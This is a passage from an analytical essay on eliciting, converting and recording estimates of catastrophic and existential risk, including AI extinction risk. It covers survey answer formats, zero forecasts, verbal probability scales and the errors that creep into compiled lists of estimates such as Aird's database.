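Researchers can measure accuracy in an experiment like Atanasov's because they ask about events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges. Rodriguez objected that nobody has a base rate for something like a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity. Karger agreed that it is hard to get from one kind of question to the other, and suggested doing it in stages. For example, researchers could ask how likely a random person will be to die from lightning in 50 years' time, when today's frequency is still a useful guide but technology may have changed the risk. Even so, a format that works well for lightning could work badly for extinction, and nobody will be able to check whether it does.

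LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel of AI experts, would be a good place to try the missing combinations. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the panel's ninth wave, in which the institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and the public about the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. One of LEAP's authors has said that the panel includes tests of framing and question presentation, and that the institute will publish more about them. The same author objected to treating the public survey as evidence about question wording in general, because very small probabilities pose their own measurement problem. That is a fair defense of LEAP's questions about ordinary AI progress, but not of its questions about catastrophe, where the probabilities can also be very small.

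### Making room for small probabilities

Survey designers can also redraw the scale. On a 20-centimetre line from 0% to 100%, everything below 1% fits into the first two millimetres, and 1 in 1,000 is a fifth of a millimetre from zero. A respondent clicking on it can't distinguish Ord's estimate for nuclear war from his estimate for asteroids. A magnifier like the one in the Dutch survey would help.

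A logarithmic line gives every factor of ten the same length. If it runs from 1 in 10 million to certainty, probabilities below 1% take up five of its seven equal steps. This makes small numbers easy to enter, but it also makes them look normal. A respondent who has no idea and clicks halfway along would answer about 1 in 3,200 on this line and 50% on an ordinary one, and either answer could be mistaken for a belief.

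Asking in steps avoids using a line. One reader who responded to the institute's request for advice proposed first asking for the order of magnitude (between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on) and then narrowing it down. The same reader suggested showing people what their answers implied. Someone who gives 1% for all biological risks and 0.8% for natural pandemics would see that they had attributed four fifths of the biological risk to natural pandemics, and could change either number if they didn't believe that.

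### Would experts give the same answer twice?

An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, speaking personally in the discussion below the announcement, said that the staff had thought a lot about framing but hadn't spent much time on this effect, and that its size surprised them. The employee thought it had probably affected the tournament less than the public survey, because most of the experts had considered the risks before they took part and superforecasters are more comfortable with probabilities than most educated people.

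A sceptical reader agreed that the "1 in X" format lowers estimates but asked by how much. If it lowered superforecasters' estimates by only a factor of 1,000 and experts' by 10,000, the employee would still be right, and the tournament's results would look very different. For extinction caused by AI, the superforecasters' 0.38% would become 0.00038%, or about 1 in 260,000. The experts' 3% would become 0.0003%, or about 1 in 330,000. The experts would then be slightly less worried than the superforecasters, whereas one of the tournament's main findings was that they were more worried.

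The reader chose three and four for the sake of argument, and there is reason to expect smaller effects. Superforecasters had no trouble writing small percentages. Their median for extinction caused by AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million. Their individual estimates for 2100 ranged over a factor of about 100 billion, which would have been impossible if they had felt confined to numbers between 1 and 99.

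This shows that the tournament's participants could use the bottom of the scale, but not that they would have given the same answer to a differently worded question. The sceptical reader also pointed out that people who know about AI can still be affected by anchoring, and that many AI experts outside the circles that discuss P(doom) have probably never settled on a figure. Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not yet tried the reference examples on experts or superforecasters. He thought it should "give you pause" that members of the public who had first given roughly the same numbers as these groups lowered them so much after seeing the examples.

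If nobody knows whether forecasters can tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, it is safer to treat the smaller forecast as if it were the larger. The reader who proposed asking in steps accepted this in theory, but argued that people who believe a risk is 0.000001% will often write 0.001%, because that already seems low enough for the least likely things they ever think about. The reader expected the opposite mistake to be rare. If this is true of superforecasters, their medians for the smallest risks are too high.

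### Forecasts of exactly zero

Some of the tournament's forecasters said that the chance of extinction by 2100 was exactly 0%. The table covers four of the questions:

| Cause of extinction | Forecasts | Exact zeros | Zeros from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 157 | 5 | 5 |
| AI | 163 | 7 | 6 |
| Nuclear weapons | 161 | 10 | 8 |
| Natural causes other than pandemics | 159 | 9 | 6 |

Most of these people probably considered the risk of extinction too small to bother with and rounded down to 0%. Taken literally, that answer means extinction is impossible, though an asteroid large enough to kill everyone is certainly possible. It also means no evidence could change their minds, because updating a probability of zero by Bayes' rule always gives zero. The percentage format let them round to zero, but nobody can answer 0% in a "1 in X" format, because every X, however large, stands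 for a probability above zero.

The effect of the zeros depends on which average is used. Seven zeros among 163 forecasts lower the arithmetic mean by about 4%. A zero affects the median the same way as any other very low answer. But the geometric mean, which people often prefer when estimates differ by orders of magnitude, is the nth root of the product of the n forecasts, so a single zero makes it zero.

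Suppose nine forecasters say 1% and the tenth says 0%. The geometric mean of their answers depends on how the zero is handled. Keeping it gives 0%, replacing it with one in a million gives 0.4%, replacing it with one in a quadrillion gives 0.05%, and leaving the tenth forecaster out gives 1%.

Analysts of the tournament data have used more than one of these repairs. One left out the zeros as nonsensical. Another plotted them as one in a quadrillion but warned that the forecasters might have meant something much higher or lower. Without the seven zeros among the 163 AI forecasts, the geometric mean is an annual risk of 0.0055%. Counting each zero as one in a quadrillion over the whole period lowers the mean by more than two thirds, to about 0.0016%, although none of the seven forecasters said "one in a quadrillion".

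Leaving out the zeros biases the average, because it removes the people who were least worried. Nearly all of them were superforecasters, so it also makes the two groups look more alike than they were. The median is the safest of these averages for data with zeros, but the answer format can still change it. The public's median was 5% in one format and 1 in 15 million in another.

### Seven boxes at Harvard

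A survey can also supply the numbers and let people choose among them. In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report how the audience answered before and after the event when asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. There were seven possible answers, each with a label, and the researchers scored each as the midpoint of its range:

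| Answer | Label | Scored as |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | very unlikely or impossible | 2.5% |
| 5–20% | unlikely | 12.5% |
| 20–40% | possible but unlikely | 30% |
| 40–60% | roughly a coin flip | 50% |
| 60–80% | more likely than not | 70% |
| 80–95% | very likely | 87.5% |
| Above 95% | near certain | 97.5% |

Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median before the talk fell in the "coin flip" range, which the paper's abstract reports as 50%. Kestin and Soares compare this median with a 2023 survey in which AI researchers typed their own numbers in reply to a nearly identical question. Their 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

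If the researchers had used the Harvard form, their median couldn't have been 5%, because no answer has that score. Somebody who believes exactly 5% has to tick "5–20%" and counts as 12.5%, two and a half times as much. Anyone who thinks the risk is 1 in 30 million counts as 2.5%, which is too high by a factor of 750,000. (It is a coincidence that this matches the drop in the public survey.)

The labels may have influenced people as well. A respondent who thinks an AI catastrophe is possible but unlikely, and has no number in mind, will find those words beside "20–40%" and be counted as 30%. Most CIA analysts put "unlikely" closer to 20%, and in the institute's public survey someone with a similar view may have answered 1 in 30 million. Some people who ticked "roughly a coin flip" may have meant that they didn't know, as many people do when they answer 50%.

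But the scoring can't explain the whole difference between the Harvard audience and the AI researchers. No range is more than 20 points wide, so a midpoint is at most 10 points from the number a person had in mind. The Harvard mean before the talk was 50.5%, so the mean of the numbers people had in mind was above 40%, still far higher than the researchers' 16.2%. Kestin and Soares give several better explanations. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Their question also included the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which the researchers' question did not. And AI had advanced a great deal in the two years or more between the surveys.

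The midpoints also exaggerate how much the talk changed the typical answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but 61% of people gave the same answer both times, and the mean rose by only 6.4 points. When the median moves from one range to the next, it always changes by the distance between their midpoints, even if the person in the middle only went from 59% to 61%. Kestin and Soares chose ranges because they are easier for a general audience, which is reasonable when people are answering on their phones in a lecture hall. But they could have kept the ranges and reported the first median as "40–60%", which is more accurate than 50%.

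### Why the answers can't be converted back

Members of the Harvard audience who ticked "Under 5%" could have believed 4% or one in a million, or had no particular number in mind. The form recorded the same answer for all of them, so no later calculation can recover what the audience would have typed if asked for a number.

The only way to find out what someone would say in another format is to ask them. The institute asked the public for both forms, and when it asked for "1 in X", respondents didn't say 1 in 20, which is what 5% converts to. Dividing other people's percentages by 750,000 would turn the superforecasters' 1% into 1 in 75 million, but that factor came from different people and one particular list of ten events. A list without the rarest events changed some respondents' answers, so it might well have given a different factor.

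## Reporting the original wording beside the number

A compiler who converts a quotation into a percentage still has the original wording and can print it beside the number, unlike a researcher whose respondents only ticked boxes. Aird does this with brackets, and official bodies do something similar when they write "unlikely (10–40%)". Experiments on this combined format show that adding a number to a word helps a great deal, but they give much less reason to do the reverse.

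### Words, numbers or both

In Mandel and Irwin's experiment with NATO's scale, participants read a forecast that gave the word alone, the word followed by its official range, or the range alone. The forecast stayed on the screen while they gave their best, lowest and highest estimates. The table shows the results for participants who had seen the full scale beforehand.

| | Word alone | Word and range | Range alone |
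|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate inside the official range | 40% | 69% | 69% |
| Average distance from the middle of the official range, in points | 20.6 | 14.1 | 15.0 |
| Average share of the reader's own range inside the official one | 40% | 72% | 75% |
| Best estimate of exactly 50% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 2.6% |

The official ranges for "likely" and "unlikely" are each 30 points wide, so a random number from 0 to 100 would fall inside either one about 30% of the time. Readers given only the word chose a number inside the range 40% of the time. Their median estimates for both words were close to 50%.

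Some of these readers may not have connected the word with a number at all. About 11% of the word-only group gave the same number, roughly 50%, as their lowest, best and highest estimates. Only 0.3% of each of the other groups did so. These people were no worse with numbers than the rest, and Mandel and Irwin suspect that they found it hard to imagine any way to translate words into probabilities. Leaving out everyone who answered between 49% and 51% narrowed the gap between the formats but didn't close it.

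Forgetting the scale explains little of the gap. Participants could look at it again just before answering. In the word-only group, those who did gave better answers than those who didn't, but still worse ones than the other two groups. Half of the word-only group had seen a version of the scale without percentages, and their best estimates were about as good as those of the other half, who had seen the percentages. A number in a legend therefore helps readers much less than a number in the sentence.

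Budescu and colleagues found the same with sentences from IPCC reports. A third group, in addition to the two described earlier, saw the number inside the sentence, as in "very likely [90% chance or greater]". Their answers were closer to the official meanings than those of people who could look the meanings up in a table, and were less drawn towards the middle of the scale. The combined format also did better in the later replication in 24 countries and in the study of the US intelligence scale by Wintle and colleagues.

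None of these results shows that adding the word helps. Mandel and Irwin's readers did as well with the range alone. In an earlier study, Knapp and colleagues (2016) told people about the risks of a cancer treatment, using either a number such as "up to 1 in 10" or the same number with a word such as "common". Both groups overestimated the risks, but the group that also saw the word overestimated them far more and disagreed more among themselves.

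The words of a catastrophe estimate can show more than the size of the probability. They also show whether it was a limit, what event it was about and how seriously the estimator meant it. These experiments measured only whether readers got the size right, so they support dropping the words only if conveying the size is the sole aim. Rees's "no better than fifty-fifty" shows that 50% is a limit, which a reader can't tell from the percentage alone. The official word "unlikely" adds much less to "10–40%", because NATO defines the word by that range.

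Readers also need to know what a range in brackets stands for. Mandel and Irwin warn that people may take the range in "unlikely (10–40%)" for the analyst's uncertainty about the event, when it only defines the word. Kennedy's "between 1 out of 3 and even", by contrast, was a range for the event's probability. A single number can be just as ambiguous, since "20%" may mean exactly, roughly, at least or at most 20%. Even a clear label won't help every reader, since nearly a third of the people who could see the official range still gave a best estimate outside it.

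### The cost of turning numbers into words

Friedman and colleagues showed that rounding forecasts to a few verbal categories makes them less accurate, which is a reason not to replace doubtful percentages with such categories. A short calculation suggests how much of the loss comes from the rounding and how much from the reader's interpretation of the words.

Suppose that probabilities are spread evenly over a category of width w, and that readers convert the word back to the middle of the category. The average increase in the expected Brier score is then

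w²/12

For NATO's "unlikely", which is 30 points wide, the loss from rounding is 0.3²/12, or 0.0075. But the typical reader in the word-only group put "unlikely" at about 50%, which is 25 points above the middle of NATO's range. That mistake adds 0.25², or 0.0625, more than eight times as much as rounding does.

Narrower categories would reduce only the rounding loss, which is the smaller part of the total. Halving the width to 15 points would cut it from 0.0075 to about 0.0019, but some readers would still take "unlikely" to mean 50%. So when an estimator has already given a number, even a carefully divided scale is a poor substitute for it.

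### What existing lists keep

The most thorough of the lists began as an appendix to *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), which reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. According to CSER, the original database gave the method and evidence behind each estimate, with an assessment of whether they suited its purpose and how well the researchers had applied them.

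This information can change how a reader interprets a number. About 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to specific models, data or analytical arguments. In a plain column of percentages, an opinion about AI looks the same as an asteroid estimate that astronomers calculated from observations.

Naming the method isn't always enough, though. Two sources used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research on influenza, multiplying the chance that a worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection then escapes. Their answers differed by more than seven orders of magnitude, and a reader could understand why only by seeing the inputs.

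Aird took many of his estimates from the appendix. In *Database of existential risk estimates*, the post introducing his spreadsheet, he says the appendix gives more detail than he does on their context and methods. His rows are shorter and easier to compare. Each lists the estimator, year, event description, estimate, source and any notes. The percentage and the original form share a cell, so anyone who copies the cell gets both.

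Aird also separates estimates that people might confuse. The May 2020 copy has one sheet for existential risks, another for conditional estimates, and a third for less extreme outcomes. The first sheet includes Ord's 10% for unaligned AI, and the second includes his 20% chance that humanity loses control of its future if it creates something more intelligent than itself.

One column in Aird's list is headed "Have I properly read the source myself?" Aird answered no for seven of the twelve estimates of total risk. All seven also appear in the appendix by Beard and colleagues, so a reader can tell which entries may have passed through two compilers. Few lists include this information, which takes only one word per row.

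Keeping the estimator's words lets one compiler catch another's mistakes. Fergus Simpson wrote of "a global catastrophic risk of 0.2% per year". Beard and colleagues describe his result as a 20% probability that we will not survive the next century. Aird, working from the quotation, noted that they seemed to treat the estimate as one of extinction, while Simpson's words suggested something broader. Beard and colleagues also describe Rees as judging the probability of human extinction, as The Economist did. Aird's row keeps Rees's phrase "our present civilization on earth", so a reader can see the difference.

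The two lists also differ in what counts as an estimate. Beard and colleagues include the Stern Review's figure for human extinction and explain that its purpose was to help set a discount rate, which determines how much weight economists give to future benefits. Aird left it out. Either choice is defensible as long as the compiler gives the reason, as both did.

By May 2023 Aird thought his format could be better. He wrote at the top of the sheet that his newer database of nuclear risk estimates essentially showed the improvements he had in mind. He offered to review an improved copy of the old database and to replace his version with a link to the new one.

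The online table of P(doom) values puts the number in the main column and the qualifications in notes. This makes it the quickest of these lists to read but also the easiest to misquote, because a journalist can copy "50%" for Paul Christiano without the note about which event he meant.

### Ord's 10%, copied twice

Ord's table gives the risk from unaligned AI as 1 in 10. Aird enters it as "~10%", without the brackets he usually adds when he converts an estimate. This does little harm, since both forms look equally round. The row also omits Ord's warning about precision, which Aird quotes only beside the total. But it does include Ord's name, the book's title, the year, the event and a "Yes" to show that Aird had read the book.

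Somebody later converted the database into a data file for software that handles forecasts from several websites. The file lists the estimate as 0.1 for "Yes" and 0.9 for "No". A text field contains the words "Actual estimate: ~10%", although Ord wrote 1 in 10 in his table. The row keeps the event and the year 2120 but omits Ord's name, the year of his estimate and the title of his book. The link leads to Aird's spreadsheet rather than to anything Ord wrote.

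For this estimate, 0.1 is at least the right number. Other rows show what can go wrong:

| Estimate in the text field | Number stored | As a percentage | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn, "33-50%" | 41.5 | 4,150% | The midpoint is still in per cent |
| Ben Garfinkel, "~0.1-1%" | 0.055 | 5.5% | Ten times the midpoint |
| Paul Christiano, "~10%" | 0.01 | 1% | A tenth of his figure |
| Metaculus, "Median: 1%. Mean: 8%" | 0.08 | 8% | Only the mean remains |
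| Pamlin and Armstrong on AI, "0-10%" | 0.05 | 5% | The range has become a point |
| John Leslie, "At or above 30%" | 0.3 | 30% | The lower limit has become a point |

In the first row, the software subtracts 41.5 from 1 and gives −40.5, or minus 4,050%, for "No", an error anyone would notice. The errors for Garfinkel and Christiano are much more dangerous because 5.5% and 1% look like ordinary estimates. Garfinkel, a researcher, had answered a question about existential catastrophe from AI, and the software's 5.5% is more than five times the top of the range he gave.

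A reader can find all these changes in seconds because whoever made the file kept the text. Checking the source wouldn't have helped if the link had led to a two-hour podcast. Being able to check quickly is probably the best practical argument for keeping the original wording, because the few people who read it can correct the number for everyone else.

The text field also contains a correction to Aird's "50%" for Rees, which now reads "≤50%". The stored probability is still 0.5 because the software has no way to store "at most".

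### A record with separate fields

The proposed record below combines features of these lists, none of which has all ten fields. It separates what the estimator said from what the compiler did. The three columns show it filled in for a one-in-X statement, a verbal phrase and a comparison.

| Field | Luke Oman on nuclear winter | US intelligence agencies on Yugoslavia | Yann LeCun on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
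| Exact words | "in the range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000" | "should be considered a serious possibility" | "Less likely than an asteroid wiping us out" |
| Source and date | Interview, 2012 | Estimate of March 1951, quoted by Kent in 1964 | Second-hand, from the online table of P(doom) values |
| Event | A human population of zero | An attack by the Soviet bloc | AI "wiping us out" |
| Period | Not stated | 1951 | Not stated |
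| Condition | Probably a war that produces 150 million tonnes of soot | None stated | None stated |
| Form | Range | Verbal phrase | Comparison, used as an upper limit |
| Converted value | 0.001% to 0.01% | 20% to 80% | Blank |
| Conversion rule | 1/X for each end | Lowest and highest odds that board members gave | None, because LeCun's own estimate for asteroids is missing |
| Who converted it | Aird | The members, when Kent asked them | Nobody |
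| Confirmed by the estimator | No confirmation recorded | Yes, but the members disagreed | No confirmation recorded |

Oman's column shows why a record needs room for doubt. Aird thought that Oman's estimate assumed a particular nuclear war had already happened, but he wasn't sure. If he was wrong, the number describes a different risk. Writing "probably" in the condition field shows readers that the compiler made a judgement.

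The range in the second column could be this wide even if everyone on Kent's board was confident, with one member quite certain of 20% and another of 80%. The conversion rule shows that the range covers different members' answers, whereas "20% to 80%" alone would look like one very unsure person's forecast. Kent's own answer of 65% could have a separate record.

LeCun's cell is blank, but the form field still shows that he gave an upper limit. A compiler who wants a number could enter "below 0.0001%" and note that the figure comes from Ord's estimate for asteroids, so that readers can substitute another estimate.

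When a source gives no period for its estimate, "not stated" is better than an empty cell, which might only mean that the compiler forgot to look. It is also better than a guess. The added columns of the May 2020 copy leave estimates without a period out of the average, which is inconvenient, but a guess of 100 years would have put a made-up risk per century into the average without anybody noticing.

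The conversion rule matters most when the compiler has done more than restate an estimate as a percentage, because it lets readers redo any step they disagree with. Aird lists Peter McIntyre's estimate for the loss of humanity's potential from nuclear war as 0.6–6%. He notes that he multiplied 2–20% by 30% and may have misinterpreted McIntyre. In another entry, Ord estimated that "something like a tenth" of the total risk would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight each other, and Aird converted this into about 1.7 percentage points.

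Some statements need more than one record. Aird's entry for a 2019 paper by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall gives three upper limits on the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes. The chance is "almost guaranteed" to be below 1 in 14,000 and "likely" to be below 0.001%. It is also likely to be below 0.0001% if the calculation uses the survival record of the whole genus *Homo*. With only one cell for the value, the compiler would have to choose between a safe limit and a more informative one.

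An eleventh field for the method and evidence would help readers decide how far to trust an estimate. For many P(doom) values, it would contain only "personal opinion".

### If readers take only the number

Most people who use a list will never open its notes. Whoever added columns to Aird's spreadsheet left out Rees's limit, although his words were nearby. CSER advises caution about using such estimates in public because less scrupulous writers can sensationalise even responsible coverage.

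A compiler can't prevent this, but can make the bare number harder to misuse. One way is to store the lower and upper limits in separate columns, with no column for a midpoint. Leslie's entry would then run from 30% to 100%, and Rees's, restated as the risk that civilisation doesn't survive, from 50% to 100%. Aird lists Nick Bostrom's 2002 estimate as "Probably at or above 25%", which gives 25% to 100%. Leaving aside their different events and periods, the averages of the limits are

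lower: (30 + 50 + 25)/3 = 35%
upper: (100 + 100 + 100)/3 = 100%

With a single column of points, the average would be 35%. With two columns, the average could be anything from 35% upwards, because all three people said "at least". The range is less convenient, but a single figure would treat their minimums as exact estimates.

Mandel and Irwin cite research in which people interpreted a range to fit what they already believed, so an optimist and a pessimist could both find support in "10–90%". Readers differed less when they were given a best estimate along with the limits. The record should include the estimator's best estimate if there is one. Otherwise, the range is better alone than with a best estimate invented by the compiler.

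### Keeping the list short enough to use

A list with ten fields for each of forty people has 400 cells, too many for anyone to compare the forty estimates by reading them all. If the comparison is too hard, readers will switch to a simpler table with fewer warnings.

Instead of the full record, the main table could show just the estimator, the event, the period, any condition and the converted value, with a link to the exact words. If estimates of extinction by 2100 are grouped separately from estimates that assume superintelligence, readers can rank the people within each group without comparing different things. Aird's separate sheets already do part of this grouping.

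The main table should include signs such as "≤" and "≥", since they each take up one character. It should also mark any conversion that depends on the compiler's judgement, using a symbol other than the tilde.

### What a blank cell invites

Leaving out the number is also risky, because a reader who sees only "unlikely" will probably supply their own percentage, as Kent's colleagues did with "a serious possibility". Mandel and Irwin's experiment shows how poor these private conversions can be. Other people can correct a bad number that a compiler enters, but not one that exists only in a reader's head.

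For most verbal phrases, a wide range with a stated rule is better than a blank. "Unlikely" might become "10–40%, if the writer followed NATO's scale". A blank is right when even the range would be invented. Aird left out some numbers from the AI researcher Adam Gleave for this reason. Gleave had answered a question about the chance that advanced AI "poses a significant risk of harm", and Aird couldn't tell whether this meant the chance of harm or the chance of a risk, or how much harm was involved.

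The compiler may also be able to ask people what they meant. This is impossible for a book whose author has died and slow for a list of hundreds, but it is practical for forty people, most of whom can be reached by email. A single message could clarify which event, period and condition the person had in mind, as well as the number.

Follow-up questions can turn an apparent refusal into an answer. Beard and colleagues describe an unpublished study in which David Manheim asked infectious disease experts about a natural outbreak that kills a billion people. At first they disputed that this could ever happen, which a compiler might have recorded as 0%. Manheim pointed out that other natural events could be catastrophic, asked for a fundamental reason why a disease could not be, and had the experts think through what such a disease would be like. They then gave useful answers that agreed reasonably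 well. Only one expert still called the event impossible, saying that public health measures would always be enough to stop it.

That expert's reason is more informative than a zero, because others can argue with it. But Manheim's questions may have changed what the experts believed rather than just revealing it. The experts refused to let him quote them because they thought even discussing such an extreme event could damage their reputations. A record of a confirmed estimate may therefore have to leave out the expert's name, which makes it harder for others to check.

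An expert's second answer may not match the first. Christiano said of his numbers, "If you asked me a second time you'll get all different numbers." Beard and colleagues point out that when an expert's estimate changes over time, it is hard to tell whether the expert has learnt something or never had a stable view. The compiler can keep both answers with their dates and ask what changed.
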